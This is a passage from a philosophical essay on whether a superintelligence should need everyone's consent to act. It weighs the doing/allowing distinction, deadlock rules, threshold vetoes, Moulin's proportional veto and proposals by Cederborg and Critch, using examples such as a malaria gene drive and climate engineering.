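In the water case, by contrast, each definition gives a fairly clear answer, but the answers conflict. The towns would choose a baseline that makes stopping the pumps an action, while the AI's owner might prefer one that makes it inaction, because the owner could then threaten to stop them. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes charging AI agents for their side effects. To prevent this kind of manipulation, a contract specifies in advance what counts as a null action in each situation, so the operator can't pick a more convenient one after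 seeing the charge. The contract also lists which parts of the world count, such as financial ledgers and messages to third parties, and exempts the agent's internal reasoning.

A contract stops people from changing the definition of inaction later, but they still have to agree on one. If everyone in the world could veto the definition, somebody would surely object to each candidate, and the AI would then need a rule for what to do without one. Any such rule would itself define inaction, so at some point designers or a political body must choose a default that not everyone has accepted.

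There still seems to be a line between acting and doing nothing, even if an AI that can always speak or act is always choosing, and silence is one of its choices. In the cure case, four of the five definitions give the same result. The exception is the snapshot, under which the AI must work constantly to keep the world as it was. There is also a causal difference between what an AI does when it keeps a design to itself and what an AI does when it releases mosquitoes across Africa. Whether that difference excuses the AI that keeps the design to itself is a moral question that cannot be settled by defining inaction.

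The definitions differ least when the AI has just started, because the world as it was, the world with the AI switched off and the world in which nobody turned it on are then nearly the same. These worlds diverge as the world changes and the AI takes on more work. They might stay similar for decades if a superintelligence only guarded against asteroids, but they would diverge within a few years if it ran hospitals, farms and waterworks.

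## Whether inaction needs consent too

About 63 million people died in 2025, or roughly 173,000 a day, according to Ritchie and Mathieu's *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (2023, since updated). Suppose that a superintelligence could prevent one in ten of those deaths without injuring anybody, and that one person objects. Under a universal veto, it must let about 17,000 people die each day. Those people can't veto being left to die, because the rule doesn't require consent for inaction. Even if the designers have defined inaction, they still need a reason to exempt it.

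### Causing harm and letting it happen

The philosopher Philippa Foot discussed a case in which five people are drowning, and you can reach them in time only by driving over a man lying in the road with a broken leg. Most people would say you must let the five drown. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* sets out Foot's explanation, which depends on how you are connected to the events that end in a death. You do harm if you start those events or keep them going, and you allow harm if you fail to stop them or if you remove an obstacle that would have stopped them. Foot thought doing harm is usually harder to justify because people's rights against interference are stronger than their rights to be helped.

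Warren Quinn gave a deeper reason. If others could kill the man in the road whenever they stood to gain more than he stood to lose, his body would in effect belong to the community. For it to be his, his say over it must sometimes outweigh other people's greater needs. Frances Howard-Snyder replied that this argument doesn't single out doing harm, because a society could also give people some say over their bodies by protecting only the upper half.

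Fiona Woollard answered that a body is truly yours only if you are protected both from people damaging it and from people demanding the use of it whenever they need something. These protections give everyone a duty not to harm others and some freedom not to help them.

A machine may share a person's duty not to harm others but lack a person's freedom to decline to help them. Frances Kamm points out that reasons based on the victim's moral status apply to machines as much as to people, while reasons based on the agent's own point of view might not apply to a machine that has no experiences. A woman who had to rescue strangers every evening would have no evenings to herself. An AI with the same duty might lose nothing it cared about, although its owner could object to the cost of the electricity.

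None of this explains why one person should be able to stop a rescue that harms nobody. In Foot's case, you have to let the five drown because there is a man in the road. If the road were empty, nothing in Foot's, Quinn's or Woollard's view would stop you from driving to the shore, but a universal veto would let somebody on the pavement forbid it. Not every loss counts as the relevant kind of harm, either. The philosopher Adam Hosein notes in *Doing, Allowing, and the State* that the distinction usually covers particular interests, such as life and bodily integrity. A bed-net maker's interest in sales is probably not one of them.

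Other philosophers deny that the distinction matters. James Rachels compared two men who want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones means to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and leaves him there. Rachels thought Smith and Jones behave equally badly, and concluded that killing is no worse in itself than letting die.

Kamm isn't sure that they do. If killing one of the men would bring the boy back to life, she thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. Quinn accepted that the two might be equally bad, but argued that killing can be harder to justify than letting die even if unjustified cases of each are equally wicked. Similarly, the police need less justification than a neighbour does to enter your home without permission, yet an unjustified police break-in is at least as bad as a neighbour's.

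Shelly Kagan rejected the distinction for a different reason. He doubted that any definition could both match our ordinary judgements and pick out something that matters morally. Suppose we count you as allowing a death, rather than killing, only if the person would have died even if you had never existed. A king who lets his penniless younger brother starve would then be a killer, because without the king the brother would have inherited the throne.

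Jonathan Bennett explained why killing usually seems worse than letting someone die. You can avoid killing somebody by doing almost anything else, whereas saving a life often takes a particular and demanding effort. When killing and letting die are equally easy to avoid, Bennett saw no moral difference between them. This weakens the exemption for inaction, because a superintelligence might save 17,000 people as easily as it answers a question about the weather. Bennett also thought it was confused to treat "I could have prevented it, but I did not" as similar to having had nothing to do with the death.

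Another reason for suspicion is that people may think failing to save somebody is less serious than killing them partly because they treat it as a missed gain instead of a loss. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two plans for dealing with a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the choice was between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72 percent chose the certain option. When the same plans were described as 400 certain deaths and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, only 22 percent did. Kamm replies with a case in which everyone stands to lose. Five healthy people will die of snakebites unless you drive them to hospital for anti-venom, but a sixth healthy person is blocking the road, and it still seems wrong to run that person over.

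Kamm's reply defends the distinction well, but it again involves killing someone. The distinction can justify stopping an AI from killing one person to save five, but not exempting inaction from the need for consent when the alternative is a harmless cure.

### When a government stands by

Sunstein and Vermeule (2005), in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, argue that governments can't excuse a harm by saying they only failed to prevent it, even if individuals can. They begin with a study suggesting that each execution in the United States prevents about 18 murders. Critics have challenged such studies, but Sunstein and Vermeule ask what would follow if the figure were right.

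They imagine a government choosing between two packages of policies that differ only in whether they include the death penalty. Omitting it is as much a choice as including it, and they assume that omitting it predictably leads to more deaths. The government will have some policy on murder whatever it does, so it can only ask which policy to have. Rae had already said much the same about legislatures in general.

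Sunstein and Vermeule also describe a monarch who has written every law on homicide, self-defence and imprisonment. When her subjects kill each other, she claims a private person's freedom not to get involved. They call this claim farcical because her laws already affect how often her subjects kill.

Lee, in *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State*, accepts that governments always act, but replies that doing harm isn't the same as acting. Hosein gives the example of a driver whose car has mounted the pavement and is heading for a pedestrian. The driver has to steer away to avoid killing the pedestrian, and if he fails to act, he still kills him. Both of Sunstein and Vermeule's packages involve plenty of government activity, but the government kills people in only one. In the other, murderers choose to kill and bear most of the responsibility.

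Lee adds that Sunstein and Vermeule's reasoning proves too much, because it would also mean that the US federal government killed people when Congress repealed federal speed limits in 1995. Researchers have attributed 12,545 road deaths over the following decade to the repeal.

Steiker, in *No, capital punishment is not morally required*, agrees that governments have special moral responsibilities but distinguishes execution, which is deliberate killing, from a failure to deter murder. Steiker also warns that if only the number of lives matters, a state might have to punish a murderer's innocent relatives whenever that deterred enough people. David Enoch, however, argues in *Intending, foreseeing, and the state* that the difference between intending harm and merely foreseeing it has no moral weight of its own when a state acts.

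Unlike a passer-by, a government also owes its citizens protection. Sunstein and Vermeule think this makes a failure to protect as serious as a killing. Hosein compares the government to a bodyguard, who must not punch the client and must stop others from doing so. The job strengthens both duties, so it doesn't change the balance between them. Nor does it entitle the bodyguard to break a stranger's leg to save the client's life.

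Lee thinks a duty to protect can sometimes outweigh the duty not to kill. In one of his examples, a prison-camp guard tells a woman, Sophie, that he will free her five children if she shoots another prisoner. If she refuses, the children will stay in the camp and may well die there. Lee suggests that Sophie's duty to her children might be strong enough, though he agrees that a father may not kill a stranger for organs to save his five children.

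Hosein and Lee are right, I think many readers will feel, that a state's killing differs from a murder it fails to prevent.

They do much less to justify an AI that leaves malaria alone. A mosquito can't be blamed for a death as a murderer can, and a successful release wouldn't require the AI to kill anyone. Hosein accepts that states have duties to help people and says only that these weigh less than duties not to harm them, so a duty to help is still enough reason to act when helping harms nobody.

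### Bystander or government?

Sunstein and Vermeule list three considerations that might excuse an individual who fails to help. People who harm others usually have worse characters than people who don't help. A general duty to help would take away much of our freedom. And assessing every failure to help would be overwhelming, especially since many people who neglect a stranger are busy looking after their own children.

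A superintelligence has no children to look after and could help in many places at once. It would also foresee far more than a bystander does, which creates a problem for anyone who thinks doing harm is especially serious. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that this view leads to paralysis, where you should do as little as possible, because almost anything you do, even posting a letter, may set off events that eventually kill somebody. The same act may just as easily save somebody, but according to Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025) in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Mogensen and MacAskill don't think this cancels out the harm, because doing good lacks the special significance of doing harm.

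Charlotte Unruh replies that doing harm is harder to justify only when your behaviour raises somebody's risk, judged in advance. Posting a letter doesn't raise anyone's risk as far as you can tell, but a superintelligence might be able to tell that it does. If it could predict that a new bus timetable would lead to a particular cyclist's death in 2040, Unruh's reply would no longer apply to publishing the timetable. Some events are probably too chaotic for any machine to predict, but the better its predictions, the more often it would have to choose between known victims. Treating inaction as the innocent choice would then forbid even trivial improvements.

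Unlike a bystander, a superintelligence may also have displaced people who would have helped. Suppose charities stop buying bed nets because everyone expects the AI to end malaria, and then somebody vetoes the cure. More people may die than if nobody had built the AI. Hosein considers a similar complaint against the state. If you tie my hands and somebody then breaks my legs, you share the blame, and governments in a sense tie our hands when they forbid us to enforce the law ourselves. Hosein answers that governments may do this because it makes everyone safer, but an AI that displaces the charities and then does nothing can't give that answer.

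Displacing helpers gives the AI a stronger duty to help, but not permission to harm others. In Hosein's version of the drowning case, you supplied the harpoon that sank the five people's raft. You owe them more than a stranger would, but you still may not drive over the man in the road.

An AI that has been working for some time will also have its own mistakes to correct. The philosopher Nathan Hanna discusses someone who puts poison in a teapot in the morning and can still warn the victim in the afternoon. Hanna thinks the poisoner must give the warning, even if the alternative is to save five other people from drowning. Under a universal veto, an AI that discovered a dangerous fault in a medicine it had supplied would need everyone's permission to warn the patients. One objector could prevent the warning, and the AI's silence would count as harmless inaction.

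On most of these points, a superintelligence is more like a government than a bystander. The comparison fits its designers even better. They have to choose whether the rule exempts inaction, and they can foresee that people will die if it does who would otherwise live. Like the monarch, they can't say that they merely declined to get involved.

### If inaction needed everyone's consent

Letting people veto inaction as well as action would treat the two alike, but it can leave an AI with no permitted option. Suppose an AI can either release the mosquitoes or not. The Norwegian who dislikes the loss of a species vetoes the release, and a mother in Uganda whose child has malaria vetoes doing nothing. The AI must still do one or the other, because the mosquitoes remain unreleased while everyone argues.

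More options help only if some of them have no opponents. Under the earlier, generous assumption that 13 percent of proposals draw no objection, ten unrelated options would give a 75 percent chance that at least one survived. If only one proposal in 83 million draws no objection, a thousand options would give a chance of about one in 83,000. The outcome would then nearly always depend on the designers' rule for deadlocks.

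| What happens if every option has an objector | Result for the mosquitoes |
|---|---|
| The AI does nothing | No release |
| The option with the fewest objectors wins | Release, if fewer people object to it than to doing nothing |
| The AI draws lots | An even chance of release |
| The AI or a court decides | Whatever the AI or the court thinks best |
| Everyone keeps negotiating | No release until somebody gives in |

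If each person objects to exactly one of the two options, choosing the one with fewer objectors is majority rule. Drawing lots gives people a reason to add options. Supporters of the release could propose 99 slightly different versions of it and raise its chance from 50 to 99 percent. Lots would also give a fanatic's plan to torture heretics a chance of winning, so other people would have a reason to buy the fanatic off, as in the parliamentary version of CEV. Inaction continues while people negotiate. If the AI could prevent 17,000 deaths a day, a month of talks would mean about half a million preventable deaths.

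When the deadlock rule names a fixed outcome, the symmetry disappears. Suppose the AI must release the mosquitoes if people veto every other option. One supporter of the release can then veto every alternative, including doing nothing, and the release goes ahead even if the other 8.2 billion people object. The objectors can prevent this only by finding an alternative that nobody vetoes. If the fixed outcome is inaction, one opponent can stop the release in the same way, which is how the ordinary universal veto works. The designers who write the deadlock rule therefore decide which outcome one person can force.

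### "Including inaction"

*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* discusses a proposed repair of parliamentary CEV that would keep the lottery but let delegates vote only for Pareto improvements, so that no one could threaten anyone with torture. Cederborg calls the proposal incoherent, arguing that every option, "including inaction", makes someone worse off, so the delegates would have nothing to vote on.

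Whether he is right depends on the baseline. Write *uᵢ*(*x*) for how well off person *i* is under option *x*, and *b* for the baseline. An option *a* makes nobody worse off if

*uᵢ*(*a*) ≥ *uᵢ*(*b*) for every person *i*

If the baseline *b* is the AI's own inaction, inaction automatically passes this test, because nobody can be worse off under *b* than under *b*. Cederborg's claim is then false, however many people there are and whatever they want.

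If the baseline is a world without the AI, the claim is much more plausible. But the AI can't choose that world, because it already exists. The closest it can come is to do nothing, and among billions of people, someone would almost certainly be worse off with an idle AI than with none, such as an investor who lost their life savings on it.

Choosing inaction as the baseline makes the repair coherent but not useful. Inaction still isn't a Pareto improvement, since nobody gains from it, so delegates who could vote only for Pareto improvements might still have no options. If the designers required only that nobody lose, delegates could vote for inaction, but perhaps for nothing else. People could also still object to inaction. The mother in Uganda would be no worse off than the baseline, but she can see that her child would be better off with the cure.

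### Restraint as a limit on power

A defender of the exemption can appeal to a superintelligence's power without settling whether letting people die is as bad as killing them. Citizens can vote a government out, take it to court or, as a last resort, overthrow it. If nobody can correct a superintelligence, people have to limit it before it acts, and a ban on acting without consent is simple to state. Rachels and Bennett could accept this argument, because it doesn't treat doing harm as worse in itself than allowing it.

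A duty to prevent harm, by contrast, could justify interference almost anywhere, since people die riding motorbikes, climbing mountains and drinking. If inaction needed consent, anyone who worried about climbers could object to the AI leaving climbers alone. An AI that is allowed to do nothing can at least let people run their own lives, even if they do it badly.

Criminal courts already accept some deaths in order to limit the state's power. Requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt lets some guilty people go free, and a few of them will kill again. Lee thinks a state owes its people both protection from crime and respect for the limits on its own power. These duties can conflict, but he doesn't conclude that the state must convict people on weaker evidence. Sunstein and Vermeule defend the same standard without relying on a distinction between acts and omissions. They argue that false convictions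 may do much more damage than false acquittals.

Restraint can be the better choice even if each preventable death counts in full. Suppose that an unrestrained AI would prevent one death in ten, or about 6.3 million a year, but might also make a mistake that killed everyone. Restraint would save more lives on average if it removed a yearly risk of more than about 0.08 percent, or one in 1,300. If the AI would only end malaria, saving 610,000 people a year, a risk of one in 13,000 would be enough. The acceptable risk would be even smaller if we also counted the future generations who would never live. It is hard to see how anyone could show that a newly built superintelligence was that safe.

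An AI that wanted to kill everyone would presumably ignore the veto, so the rule protects people mainly from an obedient AI that has made a mistake. The ease of objecting is an advantage against such mistakes, because among 8.2 billion people somebody will very likely object to a disastrous plan, if only by accident.

Exempting inaction from the consent requirement also limits the AI's power only while people can manage without the AI, as the water case shows. The argument from power therefore supports the exemption best at the beginning, before people have shut down services, such as waterworks, that they would need if the AI stopped.

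At the beginning, people also know least about how far to trust the AI. After it has done decades of good work, they might reasonably put the chance of a fatal mistake well below one in 1,300, and restraint would then cause more deaths than it prevented. But if somebody vetoes nearly everything the AI proposes, it will never do the work that could earn people's trust.

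## Narrower vetoes that allow large-scale action

A narrower veto would let a superintelligence do some of the work that could earn people's trust. Designers could limit what a person may object to, let objectors opt out of an action without stopping it, require more than one objector to block an action, or ask for consent to general rules instead of to each action. Each of these changes makes large-scale action easier but takes protection away from somebody.

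### A veto over your own affairs

Suppose each person could veto only what an AI did to their own body, mind or property. The woman who refuses to give up a kidney would keep her veto, but a stranger could no longer block somebody else's operation. If people object independently, the chance of a veto then depends on how many of them an action touches rather than on the world's population. At an objection rate of 1 percent, an action goes ahead 90 percent of the time if it touches ten people, and about once in 23,000 attempts if it touches 1,000. An action that touches nobody always goes ahead, so whether a mosquito release is certain to go ahead might depend on whether an insect flying over a garden counts as touching the gardener.

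Cederborg proposes giving each person a meaningful say over which preferences about them an AI adopts, rather than over what it does. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* argues that a clever AI that wanted to hurt someone would find a way around almost any restriction on its behaviour, so people need protection earlier, when the AI acquires its preferences about them.

In Cederborg's example, Dave likes cracking his knuckles and wants to go on liking it. Everyone else wants him to stop liking it. They agree about everything else, they all feel equally strongly about the knuckles, and nobody has views about autonomy or doing what the group wants. The AI could alter Dave without side effects. An AI built to do what the group wants would alter him, while an AI that gave Dave a real say over the AI's preferences about him would leave him alone. Cederborg concludes that no AI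 can both carry out a group's will and give each member this kind of say, and that designers should choose the second.

The rule that Cederborg first proposed, in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, protects Dave less well. It lets the AI count other people's wishes about him, even if he disapproves, as long as those wishes express concern for his well-being. If billions of people wanted him to stop cracking his knuckles because they thought it was bad for his joints, the AI could side with them. One reason for this exception is that a newborn can't approve of anything, and the AI shouldn't ignore the parents' hopes for their baby. But many people who meddle in other people's lives are sincerely concerned for them, so the exception could let the AI count their wishes too.

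Either version deals well with Gregg, the fanatic who wants an AI to punish heretics. The AI ignores his wish to see Jeff tortured because the wish is about Jeff, isn't based on concern for Jeff's well-being and doesn't have Jeff's approval. Gregg can't stop the AI from acting either, because he has a say only over preferences about himself. Cederborg calls this kind of say necessary for safety but not sufficient. For example, an AI that wished a farmer no harm might still flood his valley to make a reservoir.

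The AI researcher Andrew Critch would protect the farmer's land as well. *«Boundaries», Part 1* (Critch, 2022) defines a boundary as something that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its environment, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard or a national border. *«Boundaries», Part 3b* (Critch, 2022) compares a well-behaved AI to an electrician. Consent opens a boundary for one purpose only, so letting an electrician in to fix a thermostat doesn't permit them to sneak back later to unplug a heater, or to use the thermostat to send emails from your account.

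Both proposals have trouble with actions that change the climate. Suppose an AI plans to cool the planet by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere, and expects this to save many lives but also to weaken the rains in part of India. The AI can't exempt anyone from the effects, because everyone shares the same atmosphere.

Under Cederborg's rule, a wish for a cooler planet isn't about any particular person, so the AI can take it into account and nobody can veto the plan. An Indian farmer who loses a harvest as a result gets no protection, since nobody wished him harm. The designers would also have to decide whether a wish about a country's weather is a wish about the people who live there. If it isn't, someone who hates those people could ask for a drought there.

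The plan crosses everyone's boundaries, in Critch's sense, because it slightly reduces the sunlight reaching every yard and some of the particles eventually fall to the ground. If a veto based on these boundaries counts every crossing, any of the 8.2 billion people on Earth can block the plan, just as under a universal veto. Critch treats boundaries as approximate and accepts small crossings, such as an electrician overhearing a phone call and making a joke about it. But allowing small crossings requires a cut-off, and the farmer will want it lower than most people do. Critch thinks outsiders can detect a boundary fairly objectively by measuring how much information passes across it. That measurement could show how strongly the plan affects the farmer, but not how much he ought to tolerate.

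Warming also crosses property boundaries. Rising seas flood people's homes without their consent, and a veto that applies only to the AI's actions gives them no way to object.

Critch also counts destroying a beautiful park to build a road as a boundary violation. A public park has no single owner, so somebody has to speak for everyone who uses it. National borders raise the same problem on a larger scale. If Burkina Faso's border counts as a boundary, its government could refuse a mosquito release on behalf of more than 20 million people, including parents who want it. This veto is much less obstructive than a universal one, since it would apply only to Burkina Faso, but it protects the country's government more than the people who live there.

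### Letting objectors opt out

Critch points out that theories of bargaining usually assume each side has something to fall back on if the talks fail. For many people, that means going home and minding their own business, which works only if nobody can punish them there for what they said in the talks. An opt-out gives objectors the same fallback by letting them keep their present arrangements while everyone else goes ahead.

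How well this works depends on how narrowly the AI can confine an action. If each person has a 1 percent chance of objecting, and an objection stops the action throughout the smallest area to which the AI can confine it, the results are as follows:

| Smallest area the AI can leave out | People in it | Chance that nobody there objects |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 1 | 99% |
| A household | 4 | 96% |
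| A village | 500 | 0.7% |
| A town | 10,000 | practically zero |

A vaccine belongs in the top row, so an opt-out would let almost everyone have it. An ordinary gene drive can spread across a continent. Biologists have proposed "daisy-chain" drives, which should run out after a number of generations and so stay local, but even these would affect a whole district rather than a single house. At an objection rate of 1 percent, almost every district would have at least one objector.

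The table assumes that objectors are scattered at random. If they live together, as members of a strict religious community often do, an AI can leave out their villages and go ahead elsewhere. An opt-out therefore works better when neighbors share opinions, but under a universal veto, one objecting village would still block the whole action.

An opt-out satisfies only people who object to what would happen to them. A Norwegian who objects to the loss of a mosquito species could keep Norway's mosquitoes, but the species would still disappear from Africa. Parents who refuse a malaria vaccine for their household also refuse it for their four-year-old, who might die as a result. Keeping a home unchanged may also not help much after everything around it has changed. For example, a shopkeeper who opts out of an AI-run economy may lose their customers.

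The most extreme opt-out would give each person a private universe. Yudkowsky considered this in 2004 and suspected that most people, on reflection, would want to keep affecting one another, sometimes without consent. He accepted that a majority might instead fear one another so much that they would forbid even the slightest contact. Neither answer helps with the climate while everyone lives on the same planet.

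### Requiring more than one objector

A threshold rule blocks a proposal only if the objectors exceed a fixed number or share. Suppose the threshold is 2 percent, and each of 8.2 billion people has an independent 1 percent chance of objecting. About 82 million people will object, give or take roughly 9,000, but blocking the proposal takes more than 164 million. The proposal is practically certain to pass, whereas under a universal veto it would be practically certain to fail.

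The result holds up fairly well when people's opinions are correlated. The two spreads of opinion considered earlier both had an average objection rate of 1 percent, but under a universal veto, 13 percent of proposals passed with the first and only one in 83 million with the second. With a 2 percent threshold, the figures are 88 percent and 86 percent, so it no longer matters much whether some proposals have no opponents at all.

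A threshold also makes sabotage harder, because a hostile government that wanted to stop a typical proposal would have to find 82 million more objectors instead of just one. But the threshold must be high enough to allow for mistakes and jokes. Careless answers alone can add up to nearly 1 percent in an opinion poll, so a threshold of half a percent might block proposals that almost nobody sincerely opposed.

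Small groups lose the most protection when a veto requires a minimum share of humanity to object. If an AI planned a dam that would flood the Falkland Islands and all 3,500 or so islanders objected, they would be only about 0.00004 percent of humanity. A threshold low enough to protect them would let any 3,500 people stop any action.

Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, prove that this weakness is hard to avoid. They consider rules that decide which options a society consents to, and set four conditions:

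- The verdict on an option doesn't depend on what people think of other options.
- Two options that everybody values equally get the same verdict.
- It makes no difference who holds which opinion.
- An option never loses society's consent because one more person approves of it.

Only threshold rules meet all four conditions. But a headcount doesn't show whether the objectors are millions of scattered people who mildly dislike a plan or a close-knit minority that would be ruined by it. Telling them apart requires considering what else the objectors could accept, which violates the first condition.

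### A veto in proportion to numbers

The economist Hervé Moulin devised such a rule, the proportional veto, in the early 1980s. It lets a group that makes up a share *s* of the population block an option if all its members prefer more than 1 − *s* of the options to it. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a group with 30 percent of the people, which can block a proposal if its members all prefer the same 70 percent of the alternatives to it. In effect, the group can rule out the 30 percent of options it likes least.

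A simple procedure produces an outcome that satisfies the rule. If three neighbours have four plans to choose from, each in turn crosses out the remaining plan they like least, and they adopt the one that is left.

Moulin showed that no rule can guarantee groups the power to block a larger share of the options than this without sometimes leaving none. If any half of humanity could block 60 percent of the options, two halves with opposite tastes could block all of them. A universal veto far exceeds that limit because one person can block everything, and designers keep it workable only by exempting inaction. The proportional veto needs no such exemption because at least one option on a finite list always survives. Doing nothing is an option like any other, so if 3 percent of humanity ranked leaving malaria alone among the worst 3 percent of options, they could rule it out.

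One person among 8.2 billion, such as Gregg, can block practically nothing, but a small group can still protect itself against an unusual threat. The Falkland Islanders could rule out about one plan in 2.3 million. If only one plan in ten million would flood their islands, they could block every such plan, whereas a 2 percent threshold would give them no veto.

Their protection depends on which plans are on the list. If somebody added plans until one in a thousand flooded the Falklands, the islanders couldn't block those plans. Chooi and colleagues therefore give each option a weight and measure a group's veto by the total weight it can block. In their example, a language model writes neutral summaries of a debate 99 percent of the time and insults a minority the other 1 percent. Any minority larger than 1 percent could block the insults.

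Choosing the weights is the hardest part. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) applies the proportional veto to an AI's entire pattern of behaviour. It represents each pattern as a point in a many-dimensional shape, based on how often the AI would do each thing in each situation. A group's veto covers a share of the shape's volume. Measuring by volume gives all behaviour equal weight, but much of it may be useless or disastrous, just as most strings of letters are gibberish. If 90 percent of the options are disasters that everyone hates, a group with 30 percent of the population will use up its veto on disasters. It then can't block a plan to turn its members into serfs, provided they prefer serfdom to the disasters.

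Chooi and colleagues suggest building the list of options by drawing people at random and having a language model write what each would propose. That would keep most disasters off the list, but it fails against a majority like the one Cederborg imagines. If 51 percent of people each propose hurting the other 49 percent as much as possible, hurtful plans make up 51 percent of the list. To block a hurtful plan, the minority would need to prefer more than 51 percent of the options to it, but only 49 percent are better, and the majority can block all of those. Cederborg's rule about preferences would prevent this by keeping the hurtful plans off the list, so the two repairs work better together than alone.

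Chooi and colleagues propose a sampling method for an AI that doesn't know everyone's preferences. The AI draws a random sample of options, then repeatedly asks a randomly chosen person to remove the worst one left. By their formula, respecting everyone's proportional veto to within five percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 48,000 options and as many answers, whether the group is a city or the whole world. But a five-point margin guarantees nothing to any group smaller than 5 percent of the population. Protecting the Falkland Islanders this way would take more than a quadrillion answers, so the AI would have to be able to predict what people would say.

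An AI that guesses at a compromise may do much worse than a procedure based on people's own vetoes. Chooi and colleagues used a language model to simulate 100 people with varied backgrounds and rank 100 statements about abortion. They scored each statement by how much they would have to weaken people's vetoes before no group could block it, so 0 is a perfect score. When all the simulated people were conservatives, a compromise written by a model that knew only the topic scored 0.28 on average, while a procedure based on the simulated people's vetoes scored 0.001. The exact numbers mean little because the people were simulated, but the gap is a reason not to replace a vote with a model's idea of the middle ground.

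Dong and colleagues found another flaw in the original rule. In one of their cases, almost everybody approves of almost every option, but the only option that isn't blocked is one that nobody approves of. They propose letting people help block an option only if they disapprove of it. A further version makes it harder for a minority to block an option that has wide support. This moves the rule back towards a threshold, so a plan that 90 percent of people like could again pass over the objections of a minority it would ruin.

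### Giving "no" more weight than "yes"

Yudkowsky's first sketch of coherent extrapolated volition also required more agreement to block more futures. People would need little agreement to rule out a narrow range of futures, but a great deal to steer humanity into such a range. He gave no formula, but one person's objection would usually not be enough to block a future.

In a simpler version, each objection cancels *w* expressions of support. If everybody takes a side, a proposal fails when more than 1/(1 + *w*) of people object, which is about 9 percent for a weight of 10. A universal veto corresponds to a weight of about 8.2 billion. Giving "no" more weight is therefore the same as setting a threshold when everyone has an opinion, but it is stricter when most people don't care. If 1 percent object, 5 percent are in favour and the rest are indifferent, a weight of 10 blocks the proposal.

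Proposals that people can describe as either prevention or steering are hard to classify. A mosquito release rules out futures in which children keep dying of malaria, so perhaps it should need little agreement. But it also steers the world into the small set of futures in which one mosquito species is gone, which perhaps should require a lot. An AI would need a way to tell prevention from steering, which is about as hard as telling inaction from action.

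Rules like these would also govern any attempt to change them, so Yudkowsky soon came to fear "unrealistic unanimity". He wanted to require compromise over rules, but not over the rules for making rules, because people would hardly ever manage to remove the requirement if removing it also took compromise. He wanted a sufficiently strong agreement to be able to rewrite the whole system.

For the same reason, he rejected starting with an AI that gave every individual their own wish. He called this a "one-way hatch" because a group that makes decisions together can later let everyone go their own way, but separate individuals have no way to decide together to change the terms on which they interact. Any mistake the programmers made in those terms would last forever. He also worried about babies, because a six-month-old may have no wish to grow into an ordinary adult. An AI that followed only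 the baby's own wishes might turn it into something its parents wouldn't recognise.

A universal veto has the same fault, because repealing it would need everyone's consent. But a system that a large majority can rewrite offers Dave little security, because 95 percent of humanity could then decide to redesign him. Cederborg wants the designers to build in each person's protection before switching the AI on, whereas Yudkowsky wants them to build in as little as possible, because they may be wrong. I find Cederborg more persuasive about cruelty, where a mistake by the majority could be horrific and the minority could never undo it. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger for details the designers could easily get wrong, such as who counts as a person or how to treat infants. Cederborg's original rule would at least let an AI count the parents' concern for their baby.

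### Agreeing to the rules in advance

People might also accept general rules more readily than particular actions. Buchanan and Tullock's constitution-makers might all agree to majority rule for roads because they expect to gain overall, even though they can't tell which later votes they will lose. Everyone might likewise let an AI impose small risks. If a programme of public works cut each person's yearly risk of dying by one in 10,000 but added a new risk of one in a million, it would save about 820,000 people a year and kill about 8,200. Nearly anyone who didn't know which group they would be in should accept the programme.

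Consent in advance cuts the number of votes from thousands to one, but people can't withdraw if they turn out to be unlucky. That may be fair to someone who knowingly accepted the risk, though it is harder to justify to a person born twenty years after the vote.

It also doesn't make that single vote easier to win. Real people already know a good deal about themselves, so the bed-net maker will oppose a rule that allows gene drives, and the Norwegian will oppose any rule that allows extinctions. If either vetoes the rules, the AI can do nothing.

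A defender could rely on what people would agree to if they didn't know who they were. Critch similarly asks whether people would have decided to respect one another's boundaries from behind a "veil of ignorance", meaning before they knew their own position. The veil removes objections based on self-interest, but it removes Gregg's only if it also hides his religion from him, and without his religion he would hardly be the same person. In the 1970s, Ronald Dworkin objected more generally that a hypothetical contract isn't a contract at all. You may have good reason to accept terms you would have agreed to, but you haven't agreed to them, so you no longer hold a veto in any ordinary sense.

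The usual solution is to adopt the rules without everyone's agreement, as the American states did with their Constitution. An AI's designers could likewise give people a firm veto over their own bodies and minds, use a threshold for decisions about the climate, and put these rules to a vote that required, say, 90 percent approval. Up to 820 million people could then live under rules they had voted against. If the designers required unanimity instead, a single objector such as Gregg could reject all of these narrower vetoes, and the existing rule would stay in force.
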